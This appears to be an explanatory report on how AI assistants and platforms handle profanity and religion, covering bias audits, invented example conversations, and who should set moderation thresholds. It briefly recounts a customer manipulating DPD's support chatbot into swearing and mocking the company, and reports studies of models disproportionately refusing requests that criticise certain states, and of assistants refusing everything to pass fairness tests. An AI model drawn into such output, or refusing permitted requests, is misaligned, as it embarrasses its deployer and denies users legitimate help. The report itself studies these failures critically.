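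A developer who wants to separate the effects of language and location should send the same questions in every language from one location, then in one language from every location, and repeat each question several times. If language makes the difference, the remedy is better training data or instructions in the affected language. If location does, the company or a supplier has probably set a rule for that country, and the developer should find out why.

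### Testing whether an assistant treats faiths alike

In January 2023, a commentator in India posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT told a joke about Krishna but declined to joke about Jesus or Muhammad. People shared it as proof of hostility to Hindus. One screenshot can't prove that, because the same model may accept a request on one attempt and refuse it on the next. A useful test would repeat the same request many times for each of many faiths.

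| Request | Example | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | A gentle joke about a priest, imam, rabbi or pandit whose phone rings during prayers | Refusals, warnings and how sharp the joke is |
| Criticism | The strongest case against a faith's restrictions on women leading worship | Number of arguments, and defences nobody asked for |
| Summary | What a faith teaches about death, for a twelve-year-old | Mistakes, and doubtful words such as "supposedly" |

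The requests should cover small faiths and atheism as well as the big religions, and people from each group should check that the versions are equivalent. A request to draw a religion's founder is routine for Christianity but deeply offensive to many Muslims, so it can't serve as a matched pair. Jokes about Jewish people raise ethnic stereotypes that jokes about Methodists don't. Clergy, rituals and food rules are safer topics to start with because most religions have them.

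Some of the gap in refusal rates between faiths will be due to chance, as in an audit of dialects. If an assistant declines 10% of joke requests about each of eight faiths, a test with 200 different requests per faith would still show a gap of about 6 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates.

The university consortium's studies come fairly close to such a test. They found that when people asked about religious conversion, every model consistently steered them towards Catholicism, Baha'i and Sikhism and away from Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The studies covered advice, not jokes, and an assistant could be biased in one and fair in the other.

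An assistant should apply the same rule to every religion that moderators apply to users' posts, allowing mockery of a doctrine but not hostility to believers. Some people will object to equal treatment because a joke about a powerful church and a joke about a persecuted sect don't do the same harm. The assistant can account for that difference by judging the facts of each request, so that it refuses jokes that endanger the sect but still allows jokes about its doctrines. If a user in Pakistan asks for satire about the Prophet, the assistant can also mention that sharing it there could put the user in serious danger.

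An assistant could pass a paired test by refusing everything. The developer should therefore report the overall refusal rate next to the gaps between faiths, and treat a rise in refusals as a failure even if the gaps disappear.

### Four conversations

All four of these conversations are invented.

A man in Glasgow writes, "You're a good cunt, that soup was pure magic. How long will it keep?" The assistant says it's glad the soup worked, and that the soup will keep for about three days in the fridge or a few months in the freezer. It doesn't comment on his swearing or swear back. A few messages later he writes, "You can swear back, you know." In a private chat with an adult, on a service that allows swearing, the assistant can now swear too, but it still doesn't imitate a Glaswegian accent because he hasn't asked for one.

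A translator subtitling an Argentine film asks for the English equivalent of "¡La concha de tu madre!" The assistant explains that the phrase literally refers to the listener's mother's vulva and is very strong. If the character is shouting at another driver, "Motherfucker!" has about the right force. If he has just dropped his keys down a drain, "For fuck's sake!" is closer. "Damn it!" would be a mistranslation in either scene. The translator then says the film will be shown in the afternoon, so the assistant offers "You bastard!" for the first scene and notes that it is milder than the original.

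A woman organising an interfaith dinner asks for a joke about the vicar, and the assistant writes one about the length of his sermons. She asks for one about the imam, and it writes an equally affectionate joke about his struggles with the mosque's microphone, without a warning. A guest then uses her phone to ask for a joke about Muslims being terrorists. The assistant declines because the joke would treat everyone in a religion as a killer, and it offers another about the microphone instead. It would also decline to write a joke about Catholics being child abusers, but it would help with satire about bishops who covered up abuse.

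A customer in Delhi opens a phone shop's support chat and, in Hindi written in Latin letters, calls the assistant something obscene because his parcel is four days late. The assistant looks up the parcel and tells him in Hindi, using the polite form of "you", that it is at the local depot and should arrive tomorrow. He then asks the assistant to write a complaint to the courier using the same obscenity. The shop has switched profanity off, so the assistant tells him in one sentence that it can't swear in this chat. It then writes a blunt complaint, to which he can add the obscenity himself, with the dates, the order number and a demand for his delivery fee back.

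## Who should set the thresholds

The company that made the model let the phone shop in Delhi switch profanity off, and the shop did so. Neither the company's users nor the shop's customers had a say in these decisions. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* points out that technology companies often write the rules, design the software that applies them and judge the complaints. These powers could be split among different people.

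| Power | What its holder decides |
|---|---|
| Outer limits | What nobody may post anywhere, such as a threat |
| Local default | What happens to an expression in one place unless a reader changes the setting |
| Personal setting | What one reader sees, or how an assistant talks to one user |
| Appeals | Whether someone applied the rules wrongly |

A hypothetical case shows why it matters who sets the thresholds. Suppose 5% of a country's people belong to a minority that greets close friends with a word everyone else knows only as an obscenity. In a survey, 90% of the majority and 5% of the minority call the word unacceptable, which makes about 86% nationally. A woman from the minority writes the word under her cousin's wedding photo in a public group, and a stranger reports her.

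### Platforms and developers

The reasons to let a platform or developer set the thresholds are mostly practical, since it runs the classifier, sees the errors from every country and can change a threshold in an afternoon. Someone also has to be accountable when a threshold is wrong.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, has produced some of the best evidence on how platforms use this power outside rich countries. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares CDT's studies of four languages. Over 18 months, the researchers interviewed users, moderators, activists and company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries.

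| Language | Countries surveyed | Users who said a platform had removed or restricted their posts |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 58% |
| Quechua, a group of Indigenous languages | Peru, Ecuador, Bolivia | 42% |
| Maghrebi Arabic | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia | 41% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya, Tanzania | 22% |

These are users' reports, and they don't show how many of the removals were mistakes. Frequent users also post more than most people, so they have more posts that could be removed. The interviews are more informative because they show how companies choose their rules.

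Meta, X and YouTube mostly apply one set of rules worldwide. Company staff told researchers that this treats users equally and gives governments less room to demand special rules. Moderators found a single policy easier to learn. But the rules often start from American law and manners. Quechua moderators worked from a policy translated from English into Spanish and then Quechua, and some of its offensive terms meant nothing to Quechua speakers. Tamil users complained that platforms ignored harassment over caste because the American rules didn't mention it.

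TikTok adapts some of its rules to each region. It divided the Middle East and North Africa into three groups of countries. Moderators removed a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from the Gulf but left it up if it came from Tunisia. Kenyans could post about khat, a plant people chew as a stimulant, but Tanzanians couldn't. One Indian company prohibited criticism of the philosopher Periyar in Tamil but allowed it in other Indian languages.

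The sleeve rule may match what most people in the Gulf think, but it silences the Gulf women who disagree. Elswah and colleagues object to local rules mainly because such rules can stop people from challenging the norms around them.

Under either approach, the person applying the rule may not know the region. Moderators typically got two weeks of training and then reviewed 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves 29 to 41 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. A Tunisian moderator might have to judge posts from the Gulf in an unfamiliar dialect. Moderators often forgot which interpretation of a rule applied to which region, and some were still confused about this when interviewed.

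Either approach could block the wedding post. A worldwide list might ban the word outright, and a regional list based on the national survey would ban it because 86% of people object to it.

### Asking the public

Developers who want to keep the power to set rules can answer that they consult the public first. Three of them have tried.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes an exercise by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project in which about 1,000 American adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support across opinion groups into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it. About half of the constitution's ideas matched those in Anthropic's existing rules, and the new model showed less social bias than one trained on those rules. Anthropic later added one principle from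 the exercise, on respecting the rights of disabled people, to the constitution it used for Claude.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to contested requests. OpenAI compared their preferences with its Model Spec and changed some, but not all, of the passages that conflicted with them. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave, but Meta was free to ignore their advice.

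Nobody living in Kenya, Morocco or Peru took part in the Anthropic or Meta exercises. OpenAI's exercise reached more countries, but it was in English, which excludes most Quechua speakers.

A larger sample wouldn't help the woman who posted under the wedding photo. A representative group of 1,000 people from her country would include about 50 from the minority, and a method based on broad agreement would probably drop any rule protecting their word. To settle such a question, pollsters would have to survey the minority separately and decide in advance how much its answer counts.

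### Businesses that deploy a model

A business knows its customers and suffers when its assistant embarrasses it. In January 2024, a customer got the delivery company DPD's UK support chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless DPD was. Screenshots spread, and DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

A business has much more reason to fear an obscene screenshot than a wrongly blocked question. A customer whose dialect triggers the filter will seldom make the news, so the business is likely to set its threshold too low. A phone shop can fairly defend this by saying that annoyed customers are free to go elsewhere, but a hospital can't, because patients can't easily change hospitals to find an assistant that understands them.

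Businesses should therefore control what their own assistants say, but not which users those assistants answer. If a hotel ran the group with the wedding photo, it could reasonably keep the word off its lobby screen, but it would have no good reason to suspend the guest who wrote it.

### Users and their filters

People within one country vary widely in what offends them, which is a strong argument for personal settings. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Tuning Perspective API to individual raters improved its accuracy by 86% on average, which is good evidence that a single setting fits individuals badly. The result doesn't show whether people would bother to adjust a filter on a real platform.

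It is unclear how many users would want to rely on personal settings. In *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?* (2023), Jhaver and Zhang asked a representative sample of 984 American adults about hate speech, sexual content and violent content. Supporters of free speech were more likely to prefer personal settings to platform-wide rules, while people who thought the content harmed others were less likely to. Concern about harm to others is reasonable in the case of threats.

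Critics also say that filters leave users to do the platform's work. Defenders can point to the social network Bluesky, where users don't have to build a filter from scratch. They can subscribe to labelling services run by other people and choose whether each label hides a post, adds a warning or does nothing.

A personal filter lets the stranger hide the minority's word while the cousins still see it. But many people never open their settings, so if the platform hides the word by default, even some of the cousins will miss the post. Even with personal filters, then, whoever sets the default decides what many readers see.

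### The affected community

Members of the minority know best what their word means, and they lose most if a platform bans it. The Tanzanian forum JamiiForums applies a similar principle to whole countries. It assigns moderators to posts from their own linguistic background, considers each country's norms and relies little on automation. Elswah and colleagues found that its users were largely satisfied. But the forum has only about three million users, far fewer than the global platforms, and the researchers leave open whether its method would work on platforms that large.

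Community control can also be abused. Users in the Maghreb and East Africa organised mass reporting, in which many people report the same post or page until the platform removes it. Some used it to remove abuse that the platform had ignored, but the same tactic can silence an opponent. A platform that treats the number of reports as the community's view favours whoever is best organised.

Deciding who speaks for the minority is difficult. A grandmother may hate a word that her grandchildren use. Supporters of community control can rightly answer that outsiders face the same disagreement and know less about it. A paid panel of people of different ages, including both users and critics of the word, would be better than a few volunteers. The community has the strongest claim to say what the word means, but it shouldn't make the final decision when members use an expression to abuse outsiders.

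### Religious authorities

AI companies have recently sought advice from religious leaders. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had held talks with clergy and academics, including philosophers and specialists in ethics, who came from over 15 groups of different religions and cultures, though it didn't list the traditions. Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican, according to *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026).

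Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, attended an Anthropic meeting with Christians from several denominations. Staff explained how the models work, and the guests then discussed questions such as whether humans have souls and whether young schoolchildren should learn to read with a chatbot. Sullivan found Anthropic's engagement more rigorous than that of other companies she had talked to.

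Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, argues that religious traditions have considered such questions for millennia and that a laboratory can't answer them alone. The anthropologist Webb Keane thinks consulting these traditions can rest on a mistaken view of religion as a rule book from which a company can extract moral principles. Much of religious life is messy, improvised practice. The rule-book view mainly fits religions built around scripture, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam, so training a model on extracted principles could favour those traditions and distort others.

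Rule books leave out some of what moderators need to know about swearing. For example, a moderator can't learn how rude "tabarnak" sounds in a Montreal bar from a bishop's explanation of what a tabernacle is for.

Combining many traditions doesn't solve the problem. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. In the invented country, a weighted average would come out 86% against the minority's word. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar and member of Meta's Oversight Board, worries that AI mixes traditions until it makes sense of none of them.

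Anthropic replies that it doesn't want to align its models with any one tradition and is looking for "careful, accumulated thinking on how good character actually forms". That is a reasonable purpose for a conversation, but Fauria doesn't identify any rule that changed as a result, so outsiders can't judge how much influence the guests had.

Clergy can help a moderator understand what believers hold sacred. But they should not have any of the four powers, because they would also be deciding for dissenters in their own faith and for people outside it.

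### The state

As with blasphemy laws, an elected government's best claim to set the thresholds is that voters chose it and can replace it. But in the invented case, the majority outnumbers the woman's minority by nineteen to one, so her minority can't vote the government out on its own.

States may also affect AI systems in places where their laws don't apply. The Oversight Board (2026) tested ten commercial models with requests for political flyers and poems. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for material criticizing restrictive states and 14% of those about permissive ones. The restrictive states were China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia, according to Fortune (2026). The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* says the testers sent their requests from Australia, and calls this possible influence abroad "censorship-by-proxy".

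Models might have learned caution from training texts about arrests in those countries, for example, so the gap doesn't prove that any government asked for anything. The requests also concerned political criticism, so the figures don't measure how often models refuse to swear. But if official pressure does play a part, the public has little chance of finding out. In the summer of 2026, the Board filed freedom of information requests in five countries about official influence on AI companies. Asare-Kyei (2026) writes in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that all five countries turned them down.

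Democratic governments want influence over models as well. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) considers the premise speculative.

Defenders of state authority reply that without it, foreign companies make the rules. This is a good argument for making companies explain and correct their decisions, but a weaker one for letting a government choose which words to restrict.

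### A right to reasons and complaints

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates much of the moderation procedure but lets platforms write many of their own rules. A platform that removes or demotes a post generally has to tell the user why, which rule it applied, whether software played a part and how to challenge the decision.

All but the smallest platforms must also accept free complaints for at least six months, and can't let software alone decide them. People who reported a post can complain if the platform leaves it up. Either side can then go to a certified outside body, but it can't impose a binding settlement.

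If the invented country were in the EU, the woman could therefore explain to a person what her word means, though the law doesn't guarantee that this person would speak her dialect. The law also requires the largest platforms to publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation in each official EU language, but Moroccan Arabic, which a Moroccan family in Brussels may speak, isn't one of those languages.

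In November 2026, Meta settled a DSA case and avoided a fine by agreeing to let EU users report illegal content in two clicks, according to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026). Simpler reporting helps people who face abuse, but it could also make mass reporting easier, so platforms need to watch for that.

These duties don't fit an assistant's own words well. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) point out in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* that the DSA defines content moderation in terms of material that users provide. A chatbot that refuses to translate a swear word, for example, hasn't removed anyone's post.

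In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel argues that Anthropic's constitution tells Claude how to behave but gives users no appeal against a refusal. Nossel wants users to have explanations and a way to contest errors. Another proposal, published by The Living Library, is for AI developers to set up an internal court whose rulings would gradually clarify vague rules. Such a court could decide, for example, whether a regional greeting counts as abuse, and the ruling would guide later answers. But users would still need someone outside the company to check an internal court.

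### An independent body

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt at an outside check. Its 21 members come from many countries and choose a small number of cases. Meta must follow their decisions on individual posts. It doesn't have to follow their wider recommendations, but must respond to them within 60 days. The board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations.

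Some have had visible effects. Meta now tells users when it removes their post at a government's request and, unless the law forbids it, which authority asked. After Meta relaxed its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", the Board measured a 19.5% rise in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views.

The Board has had less success with thresholds. It asked Meta to publish how certain a classifier must be before Meta leaves a post alone, sends it to a reviewer or removes it automatically. Meta added some information about its technology but hasn't fully complied. This is a serious limit, since restoring one post does little to protect similar posts if the cut-off stays the same.

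The Board also cannot handle ordinary appeals. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals for hateful conduct. If each of the Board's 21 members decided one appeal a minute for eight hours a day, that month's appeals would take nearly two years.

Meta also pays for the Board, which makes some critics doubt its independence. The money is held in a trust, and Meta can't take back what it has already committed, but the Board still depends on Meta for future funding and for information. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports the latest extension. No other platform has joined the Board or built an equivalent.

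Nossel, who sits on the Board, accepts that it is imperfect and has sharply limited powers. But she says critics who call it toothless are really arguing for stronger oversight. A stronger body would also need access to each dialect's thresholds and error rates.

### Universal standards or local self-government

Behind the choice of who decides is a dispute about whose standards should count. The argument for universal free-expression standards runs as follows:

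1. Everyone has the same right to speak, wherever they live.
2. Others may limit that right only through a clear rule that is necessary for a legitimate purpose.
3. The majority's dislike of a word isn't enough to meet that test.
4. Platforms should respect the same limits as states.

The argument for cultural self-determination has different premises:

1. A people has the right to shape its own public life, including its manners.
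2. What a word means, and how much it hurts, depends on the people who use and hear it.
3. A foreign company that imposes its own rule takes that choice away.
4. The nation is the people whose choice counts.

The third universal premise is open to challenge because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions that are necessary to protect public morals, and the majority can appeal to that provision. But the UN Human Rights Committee says such restrictions can't rest on principles from a single tradition, so it is hard to justify removing a minority's greeting only because the majority finds it obscene.

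The fourth premise can also be challenged, because the treaty binds states, and the Oversight Board admits that applying it to a company takes "a degree of interpretation and imagination". Companies may also change their minds about using it. Claude's 2023 constitution referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the 2026 version doesn't, an omission the University of Oxford (2026) commentary calls regrettable.

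The evidence strongly supports the second premise, as *coger* shows, but it is a better argument for letting local people explain a word than for letting them ban it. The third premise is also partly right, since global rules often reflect American assumptions. But replacing those with the assumptions of the largest local group would still impose one group's views on everyone else.

The fourth premise is the weakest. If shared speech and customs give the nation a right to govern its manners, the minority can claim the same right for the same reason. If the minority forbids the word to its own younger members, those members can claim the right too.

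Philosophers disagree about how far this should go. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Will Kymlicka generally supports protecting a group from the larger society but opposes letting the group restrict its own members' freedom. By that standard, a platform should protect the cousins' greeting from the national majority but shouldn't let community elders censor the cousins.

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Chandran Kukathas argues for giving groups more freedom, provided that their members can leave. That idea suits a small forum, where someone who dislikes the rules can join another, but it is much less suited to a national rule on a dominant platform, where leaving may mean losing touch with relatives and customers.

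### Dividing the powers

No single candidate handles the wedding post well when it holds all four powers, so the division below gives each candidate the part it can do best.

| Power | Who should hold it | Main safeguard | The wedding post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer limits | The platform, with one public rule based on human-rights standards | An independent body that can overrule it and see error rates | Breaks no rule, since it threatens and harasses nobody |
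| Local default | A paid local panel with extra places for minorities | The panel can offer filters and warnings but can't order removal | Stays up, with an optional filter for the word |
| Personal setting | Each reader or user | Nobody can use it to hide a post from other people | The stranger hides the word and the cousins don't |
| Appeals | People who know the dialect and didn't write the rule | A further appeal outside the company | Returns if a moderator removed it by mistake |

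For an assistant, the developer sets the outer limits and the panel advises on regional defaults. Businesses and users can adjust the assistant's language within those limits. Religious leaders advise the panel on the same terms as anyone else with relevant knowledge. Governments can require reasons for decisions, a complaints process and outside review. Their demands to block particular posts go through the separate legal process.

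The panel is the most expensive part. A small forum could share one with other forums, or start with the global default and ask a few dialect speakers to review appeals. Large platforms have less excuse, because they already pay thousands of moderators and could assign some of them to posts from places they know.

The division still leaves some hard judgements. If the stranger returns to the wedding photo and writes the same word to mock the couple, the panel's default would allow the word, but the rule against harassment would require removing the comment. To tell the two comments apart, a reviewer has to know the dialect and read the conversation, which takes longer than 41 seconds.
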